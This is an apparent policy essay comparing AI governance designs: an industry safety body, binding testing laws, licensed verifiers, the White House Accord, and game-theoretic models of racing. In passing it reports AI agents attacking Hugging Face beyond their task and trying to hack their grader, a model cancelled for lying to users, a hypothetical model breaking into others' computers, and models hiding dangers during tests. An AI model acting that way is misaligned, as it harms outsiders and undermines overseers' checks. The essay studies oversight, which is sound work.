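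The unequal burden is the easiest premise to accept, because almost any fixed requirement weighs more heavily on smaller firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hardly any smaller developer could afford $200 million a year if that became the norm. But a shared standard can also save money. One speaker in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* argues that open standards bodies spare smaller firms from building their own systems for managing risk. The cost of a certificate should therefore be compared with what a small developer would otherwise spend satisfying each customer and government separately.

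Much depends on whether the certificate becomes compulsory in practice, which could happen without a new law if public buyers require it. Public purchasing accounts for roughly 13% of GDP in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* recommends that governments use those contracts to demand safety testing and so restrain the largest companies. But if those companies had written the tests, the contracts would protect them. Gomez has particular reason to worry, because banks and defence ministries would probably be among the first buyers to ask for a certificate.

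Frontier developers can also offer access to their own technology as a reward for joining. In July Altman proposed an international forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Anthropic had already created Project Glasswing, a small, exclusive group whose members used an unreleased version of Mythos to find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, warned that Glasswing could break antitrust law. There is a serious security reason to restrict such a model, but companies outside the group had no access to it.

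SAFA has not launched, so it cannot have reduced the number of new companies entering the market. Even if it does launch, its effect on entry would be hard to separate from that of computing costs. Mills notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already stop most start-ups before any safety rule could.

Fewer developers could also enter the market even if the companies running the body had not captured it. If the tests were fair but expensive, and buyers insisted on them, some small developers would still give up. Changing the board would not help them, but cheaper tests would.

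### Replies to the critics

Most of the proposals would not cover small companies. Hassabis exempts start-ups and universities whose models fall below his thresholds. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028, but only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These limits are a good answer to Sacks, who mainly objects to rules that reach beyond the frontier.

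However, exemptions based on a model's abilities may not last. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so they could match today's frontier models by the middle of 2027. The body could keep raising its threshold to exempt their developers, but it could then exempt models that are still dangerous, such as those that can break into a company's network.

Defenders can argue that small and open-weight developers should not be exempt, because people already distribute "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that abliteration does not make a model more capable but lets it answer questions it would have declined. A rule that burdens open-weight models may therefore have a sound purpose even if it also helps companies that sell closed ones. But defenders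 cannot rely fully on both this argument and an exemption for small developers, because an exemption would do nothing about the danger from those developers' models, and covering them would require them to pay.

A motive also does not show that a standard is wrong. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons works or fails regardless of who proposed it. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check the evidence and must decide how far to trust a company's word. Sacks admits he is in this position when he tells Amodei and Altman that he cannot see what they see in their labs.

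In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their current employees from speaking publicly about the risk to humanity's survival, which would be odd if the companies were spreading fear to win favourable rules. This is some evidence against the idea that the warnings are marketing. It is weaker evidence against the charge of capture, since a company might want strict rules for its competitors and still not want its staff to alarm its customers.

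The word "cartel" may also be misleading, because the body's founders could compete fiercely with one another and still raise smaller rivals' costs. They would only have to agree on the rules. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks that technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel and that Zuckerberg certainly would not join. A cartel that held back new models would indeed struggle without Meta, which could take its customers.

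The critics have commercial interests too, and Cohere benefits from distrust of American developers. It has agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at roughly $20 billion. It sells "sovereign AI", which customers can run on their own premises so that no foreign supplier or government can switch it off, as Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) explains. When the US government froze Anthropic's best models in June, Cohere received a "huge number" of enquiries, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Gomez's commercial interest does not refute his objection, any more than Amodei's motives refute his standards.

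Open models also have support from large developers, not only small ones. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July, Cohere and the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter from Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models.

### Exclusion, burden and pace

Critics often treat three complaints as one: smaller developers have no part in writing the rules, the rules cost them more, and the leading companies would control the pace of development. Each complaint needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

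Gomez's main complaint seems to be exclusion. A company worth billions could probably pay for an audit, but it would still object to its competitors deciding what the auditor looks for. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers seriously but worries more broadly that a handful of private companies will decide who can work at the frontier and what research they can do.

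Political theorists call this principle non-domination. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as the practical ability of affected people to challenge, review and override decisions. Rost rated six ways of governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments, and found that non-domination was under strain more consistently than most of the other qualities he rated. The ratings are one person's judgement, but they help to explain why a smaller developer might reject even a good standard that it had no way to contest.

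Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the companies' standards process. That would weaken the founders' control without necessarily giving smaller developers a voice. Compulsory membership might give them one. Lawfare lists it, along with legal authority and government oversight, among the features that separate a self-regulatory organisation from voluntary self-regulation. But a small developer that had to join would probably also have to pay for the tests, which Sacks objects to. An exemption would save it the money but could leave it with no say over rules that might bind it later.

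Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Such an agreement would hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models. Smaller developers might gain, since a leader that slows down is easier to catch. Mills cites commentators who expect a slowdown to hurt challengers most, because they depend on improving their products quickly, but that would happen only if the challengers had to slow down too.

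Karpf raises a more basic objection, that Amodei's warnings are a reason to give him less power. Giving Cohere a seat or exempting start-ups would not answer it, because the industry would still be policing itself.

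## The cases for binding law and for leaving each company to hire its own auditor

People who reject an industry body disagree on what should replace it. Some want a law that requires testing, so that no company can opt out. Others want each company to answer for its own models and hire its own auditor. Amodei now argues for a law, even though his company is helping to design SAFA. Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed the White House's draft plan for a public-private regulator, have signed an agreement that leaves safety largely to each company.

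### Why Amodei turned to the law

Amodei has asked for binding rules since at least June 2026. By then, several American states had begun to require developers to publish their safety practices, and Anthropic had supported those laws. But its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is moving too fast for transparency alone to be enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the rules he wanted to those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

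Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

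He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

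Part 2, published on 30 November, made legal compulsion the centre of the plan. Amodei still believes in a "race to the top" on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. However, this method can only persuade companies, and Amodei wants more than persuasion because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

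This argument does not assume that most developers are careless. It would hold even if five out of six were very careful, so it counts against any voluntary scheme, including SAFA. Amodei wants a law built on five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
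- Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the possible wait as 60 to 90 days.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm their negligence caused, even if they complied with the new law.

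Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The difference between 14 days and 60 or more fits Amodei's view that competition limits what a company can do alone. It also shows that a company may accept much less voluntarily than it would ask a law to impose on everyone.

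An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who could also defect. Amodei would slow them down by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. His plan therefore depends both on Congress passing a safety law and on export controls working.

His critics doubt that Anthropic wants the law he describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was its own October draft, which would have done little of what the essay proposes. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the draft would have let the government halt a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least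 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and a federal court in Washington would decide it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Cimino's explanation may well account for the missing speed limits, but not for the narrow power to halt models, because Amodei had been asking for a strong one since June. Anthropic could settle the matter by backing a bill that contained all five principles.

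### Sanders's objection to trusting the companies

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause other advanced development until federal safety rules exist. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

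Sanders objects that voluntary standards require the public to trust the owners of AI companies. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he said that people who dismiss the danger are relying on "the decency, the honesty" of the billionaires who own them. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) also reports his comparison with a restaurant that makes its customers sick. A health department would close it, and nobody would consider the owner's promise to do better enough.

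Amodei would accept much of this, since he too says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. They disagree about whether a regulator could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A health inspector knows what to look for in a kitchen, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a new model might do later. They fear that case-by-case approval would leave companies behaving just as dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

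AISI's mistaken prediction that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy gives their argument some support. But AISI did detect the ability once the model existed, which is what a test before release has to do. The argument is more worrying for dangers that a model might hide during testing. If testing cannot find those, a law that relies on testing will not stop them, and Sanders's pause looks better. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI has great benefits.

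### Three designs for a law

Lawmakers who want compulsory checks without a ban have three main designs to choose from. The table gives one example of each.

| Design | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests models before release, as OpenAI proposes | The law, by naming CAISI | Presumably taxpayers | The developer; CAISI has no veto | A proposal; CAISI's current tests are voluntary |
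| Licensed private verifiers, under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list that the Commerce Department licenses | Presumably the developer | The federal government, if catastrophe is imminent | A House bill, not yet law |
| Compulsory independent audits, as in Illinois | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | The developer; a duty to be audited is not a veto for the auditor | A state law, with audits due from 2028 |

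A government evaluator does not depend on the developer for business, so it has less reason to please the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. CAISI, whose director served for about three months, would have to keep up with every frontier release, and companies would have little reason to want it better funded if they could release their models when a test ran late.

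The institute also warns about vague definitions. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. Amodei's term "serious incidents" could prove just as hard to define.

His version of government testing differs from OpenAI's mainly in that the government could keep a model off the market after a bad result. He also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has good reason to ask for one, since the government suddenly froze its best models in June. The power to block releases could protect the public from a careless developer, but without a defined process an administration could also use it against a developer it disliked.

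The second design is in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which two Republicans and a Democrat, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, put forward on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its demands rise with the size of the developer. The newsletter amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, describes two kinds of check:

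- Large developers would publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they will not accept, how they protect their models from theft and how they decide on releases. An independent auditor would check every year whether they had followed it.
- The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Its judgement would cover models in use inside the company as well as those on sale.

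The verifier addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry about checking companies only against their own claims, because it would have to report that a framework was weak even if the developer had followed it exactly. An auditor could truthfully report the developer's compliance without mentioning that weakness.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model and campaigns for it, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose judgements proved wrong. That gives verifiers some reason to be strict with the companies that hire them, although the threat is strongest after a public failure.

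Competition also requires enough qualified verifiers. Amuseonx imagines a market with only three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for each appointment, where the shortage would work like a ban. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the market for verifiers every year, which would reveal a shortage but would not train new verifiers.

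OpenAI supports the bill's compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks audits by outside firms are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models. The two approaches could be combined, as in Amodei's second principle, which would allow agencies, licensed organisations or both to run the tests.

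The third, less demanding design requires companies to be audited but normally lets them choose and pay their auditors, as they do for their accounts. Illinois has already passed such a law, SB 315, and a proposal published in Australia in November 2026 would also make audits compulsory. A state can adopt this design without building a testing agency or a licensing system. Its usefulness depends heavily on whether the auditor checks anything beyond the company's own promises.

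Federal law could also weaken what Illinois has done. The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules on AI, with exceptions, and so would Anthropic's draft. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Cimino has promised to revise the draft to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators.

None of the federal plans looks close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, and Sanders already plans to reintroduce his. Democrats will then control both houses of Congress, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

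### The White House Accord

The Accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed it on 29 September. Microsoft sent representatives to the White House meeting that day but is not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

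1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and it ensures that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
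4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The layers are a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack. A team that built a faulty control may be the last to notice the fault, and the board can overrule managers who want to release a model anyway. But the September text set no dates. The companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and CNA (2026) lists them, citing the White House statement.

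| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitment on board meetings is weaker than the others because the companies will only "aim" to meet that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the auditor's first report in June without missing a deadline.

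### Why each company might be careful anyway

Zuckerberg and Huang think developers already have good reason to be careful. A developer that wants to sell to banks and governments needs them to trust its model, and the Accord's signatories say the controls are critical whether or not anyone requires them. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start and wrote that it should give people more confidence in each lab's technology. Trump was also pleased and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

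Some of Amodei's evidence supports leaving each company to hire its own auditor. If companies copy a safety practice because a few recruits mention it, reputation influences developers without a law. Company-by-company audits can also begin within months, while a bill may take years. Six auditors with different methods are less likely than a single body to miss the same problem at every company, and no company sets the rules for its rivals.

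A company's customers do not bear all the harm it causes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before the model that most of them ran on was for sale, so customers had no chance to reject it first. Lawsuits can make a company pay for damage to outsiders, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for the largest disasters that Amodei fears. Amodei wants to keep legal liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

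Events since July also count against relying on reputation. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents of their own, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands more. These companies already had strong commercial reasons to avoid such incidents. It is to their credit that they investigate and disclose them, but this does not show that they can prevent more.

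The Accord leaves the most important choices to each company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could hire a specialist evaluator to attack its models for three months, while another paid an accounting firm to read its policies for a week. Both could then announce that they had passed an independent audit, and a customer would struggle to tell the difference. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could make the audits more alike. It would also raise again the question of who writes the rules, this time with Meta and Nvidia taking part.

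The Accord also sets no penalty. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The text says that turning the steps into law may later make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

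In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An auditor hired under the Accord has even less leverage, since the company it reports on can decline to hire it again.

### A serious fault two weeks before release

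Suppose an outside tester finds that a new frontier model sometimes breaks into another company's computers to finish a long programming job sooner. The developer plans to release the model in two weeks. A proper fix would take two months, and a competitor is about to launch a similar product.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports the fault to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes it. A cautious committee would postpone the release, but a less cautious one could accept a filter that catches most of the break-ins, call the problem fixed and release the model on time. The Accord does not specify which choice is right, and it does not require the company to tell the government, its customers or the competitor whose computers may be broken into next. An auditor that disagrees can resign, but its contract determines whether it can publicly explain why.

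Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would make the finding. CAISI still could not stop the release, but a developer that ignored a federal warning would have a hard time defending itself in court if the model then attacked someone. That risk might be enough to change a board's mind. But if CAISI found the first signs of the fault and needed another month to confirm them, the deadline could pass and the developer could release the model with much less embarrassment.

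The FRONTIER Act's verifier would consider whether the developer's framework was adequate. A framework that allowed this release would probably fail, and the verifier would have to say so or risk its licence. But the government's emergency powers apply to imminent catastrophe, and a model that occasionally breaks into a company's computers may not qualify. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early. Anthropic's draft has the same problem, since the Commerce Department would need to persuade a court that $1 billion or 50 people were at imminent risk.

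In Illinois, the audit duty would not address the fault before 2028. After that, the auditor might find it, but only if an audit were under way at the time. The audit could even be favourable if the developer's policy permitted the release and the auditor's job was to check compliance with that policy.

Amodei's principles would let the government block the release if it judged the risk unacceptable, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Two weeks is little time for a formal process, so the law would probably need to allow a temporary order while officials examined the evidence. The government could also restrict the model's use inside the company, where it is already running and could break into someone's computers without ever going on sale. Sanders would say the developer should not have been building it yet. But his pause would end once federal rules existed, and those rules would still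 have to establish who could stop a model like this one.

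## Whether honest participation pays rivals of unequal strength

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model two weeks before release has to guess what its competitors would do in its place. It loses little by waiting if they would delay too, but otherwise it loses customers to companies that took less care. A law could resolve this by punishing anyone who releases a faulty model, but SAFA, the White House Accord and most government testing are voluntary. These arrangements will last only if companies of very different strength each find that they benefit from participating honestly.

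### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two rival developers can each test their models honestly or cut corners. The table gives one developer's score for each outcome in two standard games, where only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
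| Both test honestly | 3 | 4 |
| It cuts corners while its rival tests honestly | 4 | 3 |
| Both cut corners | 1 | 1 |
| It tests honestly while its rival cuts corners | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners scores higher whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore cut corners and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by testing honestly. Trust does not help, because a developer certain of its rival's honesty can score 4 by cutting corners. In the assurance game, a developer that expects honesty does best by testing honestly, and it cuts corners only if it fears that its rival will. Trust alone can therefore sustain a shared body in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the scores, such as a fine or customers who refuse untested models.

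In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective-action problem in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). If that belief is mistaken, better information could fix the problem.

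*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals should not race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. The paper replies that racing raises the risk of disaster for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

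Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. He models three developers dividing their computing power between research, safety and customers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, but whoever arrives first has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly.

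Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so his results are not forecasts and are more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to about 54%, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Gan expects the White House Accord to have the same weakness.

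Testing is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing its research for years. Rivals could therefore be in an assurance game over testing but something close to a prisoner's dilemma over pace. A body that asked them to test and slow down might get only the testing.

Companies sometimes hold back without a promise that their rivals will do the same. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after internal tests found it good at lying to users, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed some releases by August, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither was stopping. A model that lies to customers is a bad product, so the cancellation is weaker evidence that companies would hold back over dangers that fall mainly on people other than their customers.

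*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the assurance reading. Players in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended partly on what the opponent had just done, and players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. A company's board has far more at stake than a player in a simplified game, but if companies behave similarly, smaller developers will be the hardest to keep in a voluntary scheme because they are usually behind.

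### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much trust a developer needs. It joins honestly if

q × S + r ≥ d

Here q is the chance that the others comply and S is what the developer gains if everyone does. The private benefit of membership, such as a certificate that impresses customers, is r. The cost of delay and disclosure is d. Rearranging gives the lowest q at which joining is worthwhile:

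q* = (d − r) / S

The numbers in the table are illustrative. S is 4 for everyone. The small developer has the higher cost because it has no testing team to spare, and a month's delay may hold up its only product.

| Developer | d | r | q* | Net gain at q = 0.5 | Decision at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | +1 | Joins |
| Small | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.5 | Stays out |
| Small, with subsidised testing | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.5 | Joins |

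Both developers think there is an even chance that the others will comply, and both would gain equally from a safer industry. The small developer stays out only because honest participation costs it more. A campaign to persuade it that its competitors are trustworthy would have to raise its estimate of that chance, q, from 0.5 to 0.625, whereas subsidised testing would bring it in without changing the estimate. Felstead similarly proposes that developers pool computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller companies.

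The chance that everyone complies can be low even when each company looks reliable. If five competitors are each 90% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do is 59%. That is well above what the large developer needs for honest participation to be worthwhile, but slightly below what the small one needs without a subsidy.

Pressure can make the small developer join as effectively as a subsidy can, but it leaves the developer worse off than a subsidy would. Suppose customers start to refuse uncertified models, so that the small developer would lose 1 unit by staying out. At q = 0.5 it joins because it would lose only 0.5 by doing so, although it lost nothing before the body existed. A large membership is therefore poor evidence that a body benefits all its members.

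S must also be a benefit that only members get. If the members' testing prevents a disaster, outsiders are safer too. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units reach everyone. Joining then adds only 1 unit, so the large developer would need to be certain of the others (q* = 1). The small developer's threshold would be 2.5, or 1.5 with the subsidy, and no probability can reach either. The small developer would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. A body can avoid this by offering benefits that outsiders do not share, such as early warnings of attacks or the use of expensive test equipment.

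A member could join and still hide its worst results. Suppose that it would not be caught, and that by cheating it keeps the private benefit r and avoids d but gives up S. Honesty is then worthwhile only if q × S ≥ d, which raises the threshold for q to 0.5 for the large developer and 0.75 for the unsubsidised small one. The private benefit no longer affects the choice, because a cheat gets the certificate too. Making the certificate more valuable will therefore attract members, but it will not make them honest unless the body can detect cheating and withdraw the certificate.

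### Conditions for cooperation, and who pays

Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Everyone gains a lot if all of them do.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that cheats while the others cooperate gains little.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

The third condition probably matters most to a small developer. In the example, it gives up 3 units whether or not its competitors keep their word. The body could instead let obligations take effect only when a set number of competitors have met theirs. The small developer would then give up the 3 units only when it also gains, leaving it with 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5, so it would join however much it doubted the others. This rule needs a reliable way to check that competitors have complied and not merely signed.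 It also has to let someone go first, and a large developer with a threshold of 0.25 is the natural candidate.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large members of a group often pay for benefits that small members share, which he called the exploitation of the great by the small. Suppose a new test range costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million in damage to the industry. A developer that would suffer 40% of the damage saves $40 million, so it is willing to build the range alone. One that would suffer 5% saves only $5 million, so it would not build the range, but it still benefits if another developer does.

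Large developers might therefore subsidise small developers' testing out of self-interest. In the worked example, the subsidy costs 1 unit. If a unit is worth the same to both companies, the large developer recovers it only if the small developer's participation raises q by more than 0.25, since S is 4. An increase that large is plausible for a small company whose models are close to the frontier, but much less likely for one of dozens of companies far behind.

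Olson's argument works best when one member can supply what everyone needs, such as a test range, and works badly when a single careless company can cause the harm, which is what worries Amodei. Google could pay for the whole industry's tests and still be unable to stop a competitor from releasing a dangerous model. Small members that use the range for free may also have less say over the tests, since the company that pays for the range will probably expect to choose them.

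### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A shared body produces information about its members. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such information can make a race more dangerous, even though it ought to help trust.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

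Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

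If capabilities are public, the race is between the top two teams. A runner-up that trails by Δ can overtake the leader by being less safe by slightly more than Δ. This is worth doing whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e measures how much a team minds its rival winning. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would have less reason to cut safety.

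The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), high enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), high enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), lower enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but developers cannot choose it because they test their own models. They can choose only between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities increases the risk when skill matters a lot and the teams are bitter rivals, but reduces it when skill matters less and the teams do not much mind losing to one another.

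In the model, adding teams also raises the risk of disaster whenever capabilities are public. An evaluation body that drove smaller developers out of business might therefore make the race safer. But the model covers only disasters, so it leaves out what customers and the public would lose if a few companies controlled the technology.

For a body that publishes test results, the main lesson is to separate findings about capability from findings about safety. AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network in every attempt showed OpenAI's competitors how far behind they were. A finding that the model resists misuse, or that OpenAI delayed a release to fix a fault, reveals much less about their relative position and gives competitors a reason to behave equally well. Capability scores for unreleased models are the riskiest results to share with rivals, because competitors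 can usually test a model themselves once it is on sale.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can make no agreement, so they can use information only to judge how close their rivals are. Companies that meet repeatedly can use the same information to check whether a rival has broken its word. The shared body could see each developer's capabilities and tell the others only whether that developer had kept to the agreement, provided the developers trusted the body to keep the details secret.

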